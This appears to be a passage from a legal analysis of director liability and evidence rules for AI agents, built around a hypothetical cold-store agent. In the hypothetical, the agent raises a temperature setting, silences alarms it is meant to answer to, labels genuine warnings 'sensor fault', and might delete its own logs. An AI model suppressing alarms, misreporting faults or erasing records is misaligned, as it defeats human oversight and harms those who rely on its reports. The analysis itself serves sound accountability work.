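No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-2026. Petrin called the question untested in May, and Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, were still making predictions in June. They point out that a system whose decisions nobody can explain is harder to monitor and harder to investigate after an incident.

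Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, argues that AI leaves the legal standard as it is and changes the evidence. His argument starts from the use of AI to produce the information that boards rely on, for example by screening transactions or sorting internal complaints:

1. Directors still have to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They need not understand how a model works.
2. If AI is part of the reporting system, that effort includes knowing where it operates, who is responsible for it, how well it performs and how staff report its failures.
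3. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced, so a missed danger does not by itself show bad faith.
4. They can ignore signs that the software is failing. These "second-order red flags" include worsening performance, a rate of alerts that stays flat for no clear reason, and results that conflict with complaints from outside.

The fourth step is the most useful in cases involving agents, because an agent that silences alarms interferes with the system meant to reveal its mistakes. If a warehouse reported about four temperature alarms a quarter before it installed an agent and none afterwards, the agent may be controlling the temperature better or it may be silencing the alarms. A director who noticed the change, suspected that the agent was silencing alarms and deliberately asked nothing would be close to acting in bad faith, while a director who never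 noticed would be careless at most.

Matera thinks the extra records AI generates could help either side. That seems right, though they may help stockholders only late in the process. Stockholders need specific facts before they can sue, and at that stage they can see only the records written for the board.

Commentators disagree more about when an AI agent is mission critical. Petrin expects oversight claims to be easier where AI is central to the business or its use is high-risk. Matera thinks boards should not treat software that affects safety, compliance or exposure to regulators as an ordinary operational detail. Under either view, a large share of companies could soon have an agent that needs the board's attention. The second Boeing ruling suggests a narrower approach, because even a central business risk rarely supports a claim unless a legal violation or a disaster for the company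 was in sight.

As with strict liability, the better test is probably what the agent controls, not how powerful its model is. An airline's agent is mission critical if it schedules engine inspections, but not if it books meeting rooms. This approach fits *Marchand*, where the important risk was contaminated ice cream rather than any piece of equipment.

### The duty to take reasonable care

Directors also have a duty of care. In Delaware this includes informing themselves, before a decision, of "all material information reasonably available to them" (*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, 1985, quoted by Petrin). The directors in that case approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk and without seeing the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, which alarmed directors so much that the state authorised exculpation clauses the next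 year.

The *business judgment rule* also protects directors. Delaware courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith and on an informed basis, and will not replace that decision with their own view unless the claimant rebuts the presumption. The same presumption covers how a board chooses to respond to a red flag.

Australia and the UK require less proof of wrongdoing. Under section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, directors and officers must take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position at the same company, with the same responsibilities. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 covers only directors. It sets a minimum standard for all of them and a higher one for those who know more, so a software engineer on a board has to use what they know about software.

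| | Delaware oversight duty | Delaware duty of care | Australia, s 180 | UK, s 174 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault required | Bad faith | Gross negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Lack of reasonable care |
| Can the company excuse directors in advance? | No | Yes, from damages | No | No |
| Protection for business decisions | Presumption of good faith | Presumption of good faith and an informed decision | Statutory rule with four conditions | No statutory rule, but judges are reluctant to second-guess honest decisions |

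The four Australian conditions are good faith and a proper purpose, no material personal interest, adequate information, and a rational belief that the decision is in the company's best interests. The directors must also have actually made a decision. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the rule could not protect the directors in ASIC's case against the casino company Star, because ASIC accused them of failing to oversee risks about which they had made no specific decision. So a board that discusses and approves an agent's powers may be better protected than one that never considers them.

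The closest English case to that of an AI agent involves Nick Leeson, a trader who lost £827 million in Singapore and destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. He ran both the trading desk and the office that was supposed to check its trades. Northgate's agent similarly controlled both the temperature and the alarms. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three directors who had failed to supervise the business properly, and held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

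### *ASIC v Bekier*

The leading recent test of the Australian duty is ASIC's case against 11 directors and executives of Star Entertainment, which ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Star's largest junket customer, Suncity, brought in wealthy gamblers and had its own private room, Salon 95. Star kept dealing with Suncity despite reported links to crime and warnings about money laundering. It also let gamblers draw money with China UnionPay cards, although the card company prohibited their use for gambling. When National Australia Bank asked about this, Star sent it misleading answers. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings, and *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports the final penalties, in Australian dollars.

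| Defendant | Main failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive and a director | Mishandled the risks from Suncity and did not properly escalate the card problem to the board | $700,000 penalty, six-year ban |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | Did not properly inform the board about Suncity, and was involved in misleading the bank | $400,000 penalty, seven-year ban |
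| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Did not tell two board meetings what he knew about Salon 95 | $180,000 penalty, 18-month ban, on agreed facts |
| Harry Theodore, later chief financial officer | Did not stop a misleading email to the bank | $60,000 penalty, nine-month ban, on agreed facts |
| Seven non-executive directors | None proved | Claims dismissed |

Bekier won on some points. He did not breach his duty by approving more credit for two junket customers (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). He and Martin must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs (ASIC, *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, 2026).

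The non-executive directors won even though Justice Michael Lee found that they had generally not applied an enquiring mind to the information they had. In the penalty judgment, he warned against reading the result as approval of how they ran the board. ASIC lost partly because of the case it chose to bring. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) explains that ASIC accused the executives of withholding information from the board while also accusing the board of missing the warnings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026) holds that it is irrelevant what a reasonable director would have done with information the actual director did not have.

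A Delaware court would probably reach a similar result. The Australian court held liable the people who knew and did not pass the information on, but not those who received incomplete reports. The main difference is that the Australian test does not require bad faith, so carelessness was enough to bar the executives from managing companies for years. ASIC has said it will not appeal the ruling on the non-executive directors.

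### Directors who rely on AI

Lee also discussed directors' own use of AI. His remarks were not necessary to the result, but they are among the first by any judge on the subject. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to work through board papers, which have become very long, but he did not accept their length as an excuse for not understanding them. He considered an AI summary no substitute for reading the papers carefully, because technology may help a director understand but "cannot displace judgment". He wrote that boards should adopt formal policies on AI "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use".

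Many statutes protect directors who rely on other people. Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes reliance to be reasonable if the director acted in good faith, made an independent assessment and relied on a suitable employee, adviser, fellow director or committee. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, doubts that this covers advice from software and points out that the expert must be a person. Directors also have to assess the advice independently, which is hard if nobody can find out what data or reasoning produced it.

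Delegation raises the same problem, because section 198D lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, an employee or "any other person", and software is none of these. A board can delegate to a manager who then uses AI, but Bell asks whether this is in substance a delegation to the AI if the manager merely passes the task on. He suggests that managers tell the board if they used AI for a report, how they checked the output and whether they consider it reliable.

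Delaware's equivalent, section 141(e), protects good-faith reliance on company records, on officers, employees and committees, and on carefully selected experts. Petrin says that AI tools fall outside such provisions. Matera thinks directors can still rely on the officers, experts and vendors responsible for a system, if they know enough about the system and review that reliance from time to time. These views are compatible, since Petrin is discussing the software and Matera the people responsible for it. Directors might also argue that an AI-generated report is a company record, though that would be easier to accept for a list of temperatures than for an agent's claim to have found a "sensor fault".

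Directors whose use of AI falls outside these provisions have not necessarily been careless, but they must defend their conduct under the ordinary test. Petrin would apply the conditions for relying on an expert by analogy, so directors should use the output in good faith, choose the system carefully and ask it only questions that it can answer well. He adds that directors may one day breach their duties by *not* using AI, once it is common and clearly improves results. At present, as Goodwin (2026) states, AI can serve a director's duties but can "discharge neither" the duty of care nor the duty of oversight.

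### Whether claims against companies should shape directors' duties

Since courts have said little about boards and AI, Petrin looks to the cases against companies for guidance. If a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements, its directors should make sure that someone tests the chatbot and warns customers about mistakes. If a court finds that releasing a product created a foreseeable danger, boards that sell similar products should ask about that danger. He cites the Harvard law professor John Coates, who asked what the directors of Meta and Alphabet should do after a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms. Petrin thinks a board that does nothing about a harm already proved in court will struggle to defend itself.

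This is a sensible guide to what a careful board would do, but it is less useful for proving bad faith. Under the second Boeing ruling, a red flag must relate closely to the harm that followed. A verdict against a company's own product may qualify, but one against a competitor with a different product usually does not. The Air Canada decision, for example, would give Northgate's directors a reason to think about their agents, but not evidence that a particular agent was silencing alarms.

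Petrin also predicts that managers' personal liability may eventually matter little. He would make companies directly responsible for using AI safely, without asking which individual made a mistake. Managers would mainly be responsible for setting up good systems and controls.

Victims would have less to prove, as they would under strict liability. But company liability falls on stockholders, who may have had no influence over the agent, and it does not help a victim if the company is insolvent. Personal liability also gives managers a reason to report bad news they would rather hide. Lee justified the penalties at Star mainly by the need to deter others, and that reason applies equally when the person who kept quiet was supervising software. Directors' duties could still move in the direction Petrin describes, since a duty to design good reporting systems is already most of what *Caremark*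 requires.

### Northgate's board under both tests

Whether Northgate's directors are personally liable depends on what information they received besides the "no incidents" report, and on whether they had set up any way to hear about problems with the agent.

| Record | Under the oversight duty | Under a duty of reasonable care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of any meeting that approved the agent | Whether the board made someone responsible for it | Whether directors asked about its power over alarms, and whether they made a decision that the business judgment rule could protect |
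| Instructions for preparing the risk report | Whether managers had to report silenced alarms | Whether the report could have told a reasonable director what mattered |
| Earlier risk reports | Whether directors knowingly ignored a sudden fall in alarms | Whether a reasonable director would have noticed the fall and asked why |
| Drafts of the "no incidents" report | Whether anyone removed a warning, and who knew | The same |
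| Alerts about the two earlier alarms, with their recipients | Whether any director received one | Whether a director had reason to doubt the report |
| Minutes of the meeting that received the report | Whether the board discussed the agent at all | What questions directors asked, and what answers they got |

Under the first branch of the oversight duty, a regular risk report is a good start for the defence. A stockholder would rely on *Marchand* and argue that the report was a formality that never covered the safety of the stored goods. That argument is reasonable if running cold stores is most of Northgate's business and the minutes show no discussion of temperature control. It is weaker if the store is one of 200 buildings Northgate manages, most of them offices.

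The stockholder also has to address the distinction between business and legal risk. American rules require wholesale distributors to store prescription drugs at suitable temperatures, but they do not automatically apply to a contractor that runs the refrigeration. If Northgate broke no such rule, a judge could class the spoiled stock as an ordinary business loss. The stockholder would then need evidence that the directors saw a disaster coming for the company itself.

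The second branch almost certainly fails, because nothing suggests that a red flag reached the directors. A court may attribute the operations manager's knowledge to Northgate, but the directors themselves must have acted in bad faith. Even a fuller report might not have made them liable. If the directors had been told that the agent had silenced two alarms and that engineers were checking the sensors, they could reasonably have left the matter to management. A report that both alarms had been genuine and that the agent could still silence the next one would have been much harder to ignore in good faith.

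If Northgate were an Australian or English company, its directors would have to show only reasonable care, and they could normally trust a manager's report unless something should have made them suspicious. A single line reading "no incidents" might not be enough. But if earlier reports had listed several alarms each quarter, a careful director would have asked why they had stopped. The directors would also have to explain why nobody questioned letting one agent control both the temperature and the alarm. Under *Barings*, that is the stronger criticism, provided they knew about this arrangement or would have learned of it through proper supervision.

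The operations manager is at greater risk of personal liability than any director. A Delaware court would first decide whether the manager ranks as an officer, which depends on actual authority as well as title. An officer who believed that the alarms were genuine and hid them from the board could be liable for bad faith under *McDonald's*. If Northgate itself sued, gross negligence would be enough. An honest belief that both sensors were faulty would be a good defense against the claim of bad faith, but a poor one against the claim of gross negligence if the manager had never asked anyone to check them.

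Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a manager too junior to be an officer must still make a reasonable effort to pass on important information to the employer. In Australia, "officer" includes people who take part in decisions affecting a substantial part of the business, so someone who ran all of Northgate's operations might well face the kind of claim that succeeded against Star's executives. In England, the employer could sue the manager for breach of the employment contract. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords held that a careless lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for the damages it owed the man he had injured. Employers rarely use that right because few employees could pay.

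The facts do not establish who wrote "no incidents". If the manager reported both alarms to an executive who left them out, most of the exposure shifts to the executive. If the form asked only about incidents that had caused a loss, the entry may have been literally true, and the person who designed the form has more to explain than the person who filled it in. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for their most important risks, keep clear routes for escalating problems, and record what they did about them. Northgate could have done this with a line in each risk report giving the number of alarms the agent had silenced and the name of the person who had checked them.

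## Proving the case in court with the agent's logs

Suppose the wholesaler sues Northgate for negligence in a US federal court. Northgate must first preserve its log and hand it over. A judge then decides whether the jury may see it (*admissibility*), and the jury decides how much it proves (*weight*). A log with a 19-minute gap, for example, can be admissible even if it proves little. Lawyers who attack an agent's log often confuse the two questions.

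### The duty to preserve

American courts require a party to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. Northgate's duty probably began the day it learned that $2.4 million of another company's stock had spoiled. If a routine 30-day deletion schedule had already erased the records of the two earlier alarms, Northgate would normally face no penalty for losing them.

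Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. The court asks five questions:

1. Did the information exist, and should the party have kept it for the lawsuit?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the court may order whatever is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the wholesaler tell the jury about the loss.
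5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Under the third question, the court will not penalise Northgate for losing its copy of the agent's requests if the wholesaler can get them from the company that hosts the model.

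### Getting records from Northgate and its suppliers

Under Rule 34, the wholesaler can demand documents in Northgate's "possession, custody, or control". Control includes records that Northgate has a legal right to obtain from someone else, so the wholesaler can demand the model host's logs if Northgate's contract entitles Northgate to them. Rule 26 limits demands to material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. A request for the full text that the model received at 13:00 is more likely to succeed than one for "all AI records". If Northgate objects that its instructions to the agent are a trade secret, the judge will probably let only the lawyers and experts see them.

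The wholesaler can use Rule 45 to subpoena suppliers that are not part of the lawsuit. These companies usually have no duty to keep records until they receive the subpoena, so the host may delete its records if the wholesaler waits a few weeks. The federal Stored Communications Act forbids the email provider to disclose the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena, but the provider may disclose delivery times. The wholesaler already has a copy of the 09:10 email, so it needs only the delivery time.

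Courts have ordered large disclosures from AI companies. In the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Although the agent cannot testify under oath, the wholesaler can use Rule 30(b)(6) to require Northgate to name a person who will testify on the company's behalf about listed topics, such as who could change the agent's permissions. That person must find out beforehand what the company knows, and cannot simply reply that the agent handled it.

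### Authentication

The wholesaler must next show that the log is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log genuine. Three provisions are particularly useful for logs.

| Rule | What it requires | At the cold store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the software writes an entry whenever the agent calls a tool |
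| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate to the same effect, instead of live testimony | The engineer signs a certificate, and Northgate gets a chance to challenge it |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a digital check, usually a comparison of hashes, identifies a copy as true | An investigator certifies that the exhibit has the same hash as the file on Northgate's server |

A matching hash does not prove that the log entries are true, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) has a similar limit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, notes that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

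The words "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) suggest a stricter test than the rule imposes. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee's reporter wrote a memo criticising the rule for conflating authenticity with reliability, but warned that repeal could make simple machine evidence harder to authenticate. For now, a judge could admit Northgate's log based on an engineer's description of the software and leave most doubts about individual entries to the jury.

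A party might also claim that someone used AI to forge the log. Under the committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), the challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the log would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs of forgery that the committee's reporter has suggested a challenger could cite, including inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. A genuine log can have both for innocent reasons; its timestamps may be inconsistent, for example, because a controller's clock runs four minutes fast. The committee has not adopted the draft, partly because few judges have seen the problem. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, 15 said that a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

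### Why most of the log is not hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, so a record that a machine generates by itself usually isn't hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had still been in Mexico at the time. Prosecutors responded with a Google Earth image that showed a marker on the American side, labelled with the coordinates an officer had recorded. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it. It would have been hearsay if an officer had placed and labelled it by hand.

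The entry recording the 13:00 command is like the program's marker. The wholesaler's email is different because a person wrote it. The wholesaler can still use the email to prove that Northgate's system received a warning, since a warning matters whether or not it is correct. To prove that the medicines spoiled above 5 °C, the wholesaler needs a witness or the manufacturer's data.

A note that an employee typed into the log would be hearsay if Northgate offered it to prove its contents, but it might be admissible under the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). The employee, or whoever informed them, must have known the facts, and the employee must have written the note at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude the note if its source or preparation looks untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused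 to treat a railway's accident report as a routine business record because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. An account that Northgate asked its agent to write after the loss would face the same objection.

### Whether the agent's reasons should be treated differently

Under the present definition, neither "sensor fault" nor the 13:00 command is hearsay, because no person asserted either. This is awkward because the hearsay rule exists to guard against people misperceiving, misremembering and lying, and agents' explanations and reasoning traces have comparable weaknesses. A record of a command has far fewer.

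One of the two main proposals for dealing with this comes from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would apply. Bellin's change would not exclude every AI statement, because the existing hearsay exceptions would also apply.

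The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks hearsay rules are a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee would instead test the output for reliability, as courts do with expert testimony. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, objects to comparing AI output with either hearsay or expert testimony, because it is neither testimony nor a human opinion. That description is accurate, but it does not help a judge decide how to treat output that a party offers as if it were an opinion.

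Bellin's approach has an advantage in cases like this one. Courts already let a party use an opponent's own statements against it. If they extended that rule along with the definition, the wholesaler could use the "sensor fault" entry against Northgate, but Northgate would need an exception to use it as proof that a sensor had failed. That seems fair, because Northgate chose the agent and controlled its records. Until the law changes, a judge can get close to the same result by admitting the entry as proof of what the agent wrote and requiring other evidence that a sensor was faulty.

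### Expert evidence

Jurors will need experts to explain how the agent's software works and how long the medicines could survive at 7 °C. Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges can also consider a method's known error rate.

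Many courts used to let doubtful experts testify and leave the jury to discount them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that Rule 702 was amended in 2023 because judges were treating requirements for admission as questions of weight. Suppose the wholesaler's expert reports that Northgate's agent raised the setting to 7 °C in 80 of 100 reruns, but the host had replaced the model since the loss. Under the amended rule, the judge must decide whether tests on the new model are reliable evidence about the old one. If the model was the same and the only complaint is that 100 reruns are too few for a precise estimate, the question is more likely one for the jury.

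An expert who relied only on a language model to find the faulty step would have trouble defending the error rate. In Xu and Gao's tests, the best of three models found the step in fewer than six runs out of ten. The expert could defend using the model to choose which log entries to examine and then checking those entries against the controller's history.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by having an employee print out an AI system's conclusions, without calling anyone who understands the system. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence coming from a witness. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

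The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the rule covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, read literally, even a computer printout is machine-generated. The committee's redraft of May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence instead and makes several other changes:

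- The party offering the output must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", other proof may be enough.
- That party must give reasonable notice, so that the other side can prepare.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments.

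This definition fits an AI agent well, but a thermostat also makes decisions that affect a real environment, so the definition's scope is still disputed.

Under the draft note, judges would ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it. A company that kept poor logs would find it harder to use its agent's conclusions in its own defence.

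Commenters also disagreed about whether courts need the rule yet. Some saw no existing problem, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted a standard written for machines. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that judges should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". But a separate standard would subject the same output to one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

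Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* raises an objection about what happens after admission that is harder to answer, which is whether a party can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Under the redraft, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. In its note, the committee accepts this concern and suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Requiring the expert to testify at trial as well would be better when the evidence matters to the result.

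Rule 707 has no legal force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

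The rule would affect only part of Northgate's log. The 13:00 entry records an act, and a witness who saw someone turn a dial could describe that without being an expert. "Sensor fault" is a diagnosis, which a refrigeration engineer would give as expert testimony under Rule 702. To use it as proof that a sensor had failed, Northgate would have to show under the redraft that the agent could diagnose faults reliably.

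### The English presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

The log would be easier to get admitted in an English civil case, because the Civil Evidence Act 1995 lets courts hear hearsay and decide what weight to give it. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly. If the other party shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on a document it produced. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, and in 2000 the presumption replaced it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

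The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows the harm that can result when courts rely on faulty computer records. Horizon reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office treated the subpostmasters who ran them as debtors or thieves. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In 2007, Lee Castleton lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £25,000 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch data remotely. Parliament quashed convictions by statute in May 2024.

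It is less clear how much of this the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* is by a writer who has followed the cases and knows of none in which anyone quoted the presumption. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Repealing the presumption would not have made the Post Office disclose what it knew, but the presumption makes poor disclosure much more damaging. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, rebutting it takes evidence that is rarely available without access to the system. Subpostmasters had to find faults in software that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect.

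The presumption also works poorly for AI agents. A language model that invents an explanation may be working as its developer built it, so presuming that it worked properly does not show that the explanation is true. At the cold store, the presumption could even support both sides. If the alarm system was working properly, the alarm was genuine, but Northgate would say that if the agent was working properly, the sensor was faulty. A judge would need other evidence to resolve the conflict.

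The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. The reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts produced by a system like Horizon, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. An action log contains both kinds, because it captures the command the agent sent and reproduces an explanation the agent generated.

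In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if it was unchallenged, beyond reasonable challenge, or reliable in the court's view. She withdrew it after discussions with the government. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister intended to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He added that, according to the minister's letter, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must meet formal test protocols.

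New criminal rules would not help the wholesaler. Baroness Kidron had already told the Lords that the presumption applies in civil cases too (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). Hansard records that Lord Arbuthnot asked in the March debate whether the Civil Procedure Rules would also change. Until they do, a party challenging an agent's log in an English civil case should ask early for error reports, software changes and access records, the documents most likely to rebut the presumption.

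### When the log is missing

If a log is lost, the wholesaler must still prove its claim, and Northgate must still prove its defences, such as the wholesaler's failure to watch its sensor. If nobody can establish what happened, the party with the burden of proof loses on that point. EU law presumes a defect when a defendant withholds evidence, but this helps only injured individuals, not a company like the wholesaler.

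When logs are missing, a party may still be able to prove its case with the help of an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. For electronic records in federal court, Rule 37(e) allows this inference only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Even serious carelessness is not enough, as the federal appeals court in New York confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025).

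The 19-minute gap therefore has different consequences depending on its cause:

- If the agent was idle, nothing is missing.
- If the logging software failed, Rule 37(e) does not apply, because Northgate did not lose a record that never existed. The wholesaler could still argue that it was careless to run the agent without a working log.
- If an automatic schedule deleted the entries after the loss because nobody switched it off, the court can cure any harm to the wholesaler but cannot presume that the entries were damaging.
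- If an employee deleted those 19 minutes after the wholesaler complained and left the rest alone, a judge could well find the necessary intent.

An agent with access to its own logs might also delete them. The deletion could count as Northgate's act, but the rule requires intent, and perhaps no human had any. As in a fraud case, a court would have to decide whether software can supply a company's state of mind. The wholesaler would do better to argue that Northgate failed to take reasonable steps when it gave the agent that access, and to ask for measures that cure the harm.

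Even a proper inference has limits. If Northgate had deliberately destroyed the model's input from 13:00, the obvious conclusion would be that the input contained the email. What jurors should conclude about the period from 13:20 to 13:39 is less clear, because nobody has suggested what the agent did then.

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information. Some federal courts still allow an adverse inference when a party carelessly loses a physical object, so Northgate should make sure nobody throws away the sensor its agent flagged as faulty.

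English judges have more freedom. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce them, the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had a duty to measure the noise on its ships but never did. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should look benevolently on the evidence of a worker who had lost his hearing, and critically on the employer's. If Northgate had a duty to record its agent's actions but kept no log, an English court could apply the same reasoning.

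### What the wholesaler has to prove

The wholesaler does not need every fact in the table below for its negligence claim. Human knowledge matters mainly for foreseeability and punitive damages, and the board's knowledge matters mainly for a claim against the directors.

| Fact | What the log shows | What the log cannot show | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The act | The agent sent a command for 7 °C at 13:00 and silenced an alarm at 13:51 | Whether the commands took effect, or what happened from 13:20 to 13:39 | Controller and alarm histories; the model host's request records |
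| The permission | Neither step waited for approval | Who granted the powers, or what limits people understood them to have | Permission settings and their change history; written instructions; testimony from whoever set up the agent |
| Receipt of the email | That the email was in the model's input, if the log saved that input | That the email never arrived, if the log does not mention it | Mail server's delivery record; saved model inputs; the agent's memory |
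| Human knowledge | The agent silenced two earlier alarms, if those entries survive | Whether anyone read the entries or understood the danger | The operations manager's messages and testimony; alert recipients; records of who opened the log |
| Carelessness | The agent could silence alarms without a human | What a reasonable company would have done, and at what cost | Test results; risk assessments; industry practice; an expert on building controls |
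| Causation | The order of the commands and the alarm | When the stock passed 5 °C, and whether a response at 13:51 would have saved it | Readings from the wholesaler's sensor; stability data from the medicines' manufacturer; inspection of the cooling unit |
| Board knowledge | Nothing, unless the system sent alerts to directors | What directors read, asked or suspected | Board minutes; drafts of the "no incidents" report; directors' emails and testimony |
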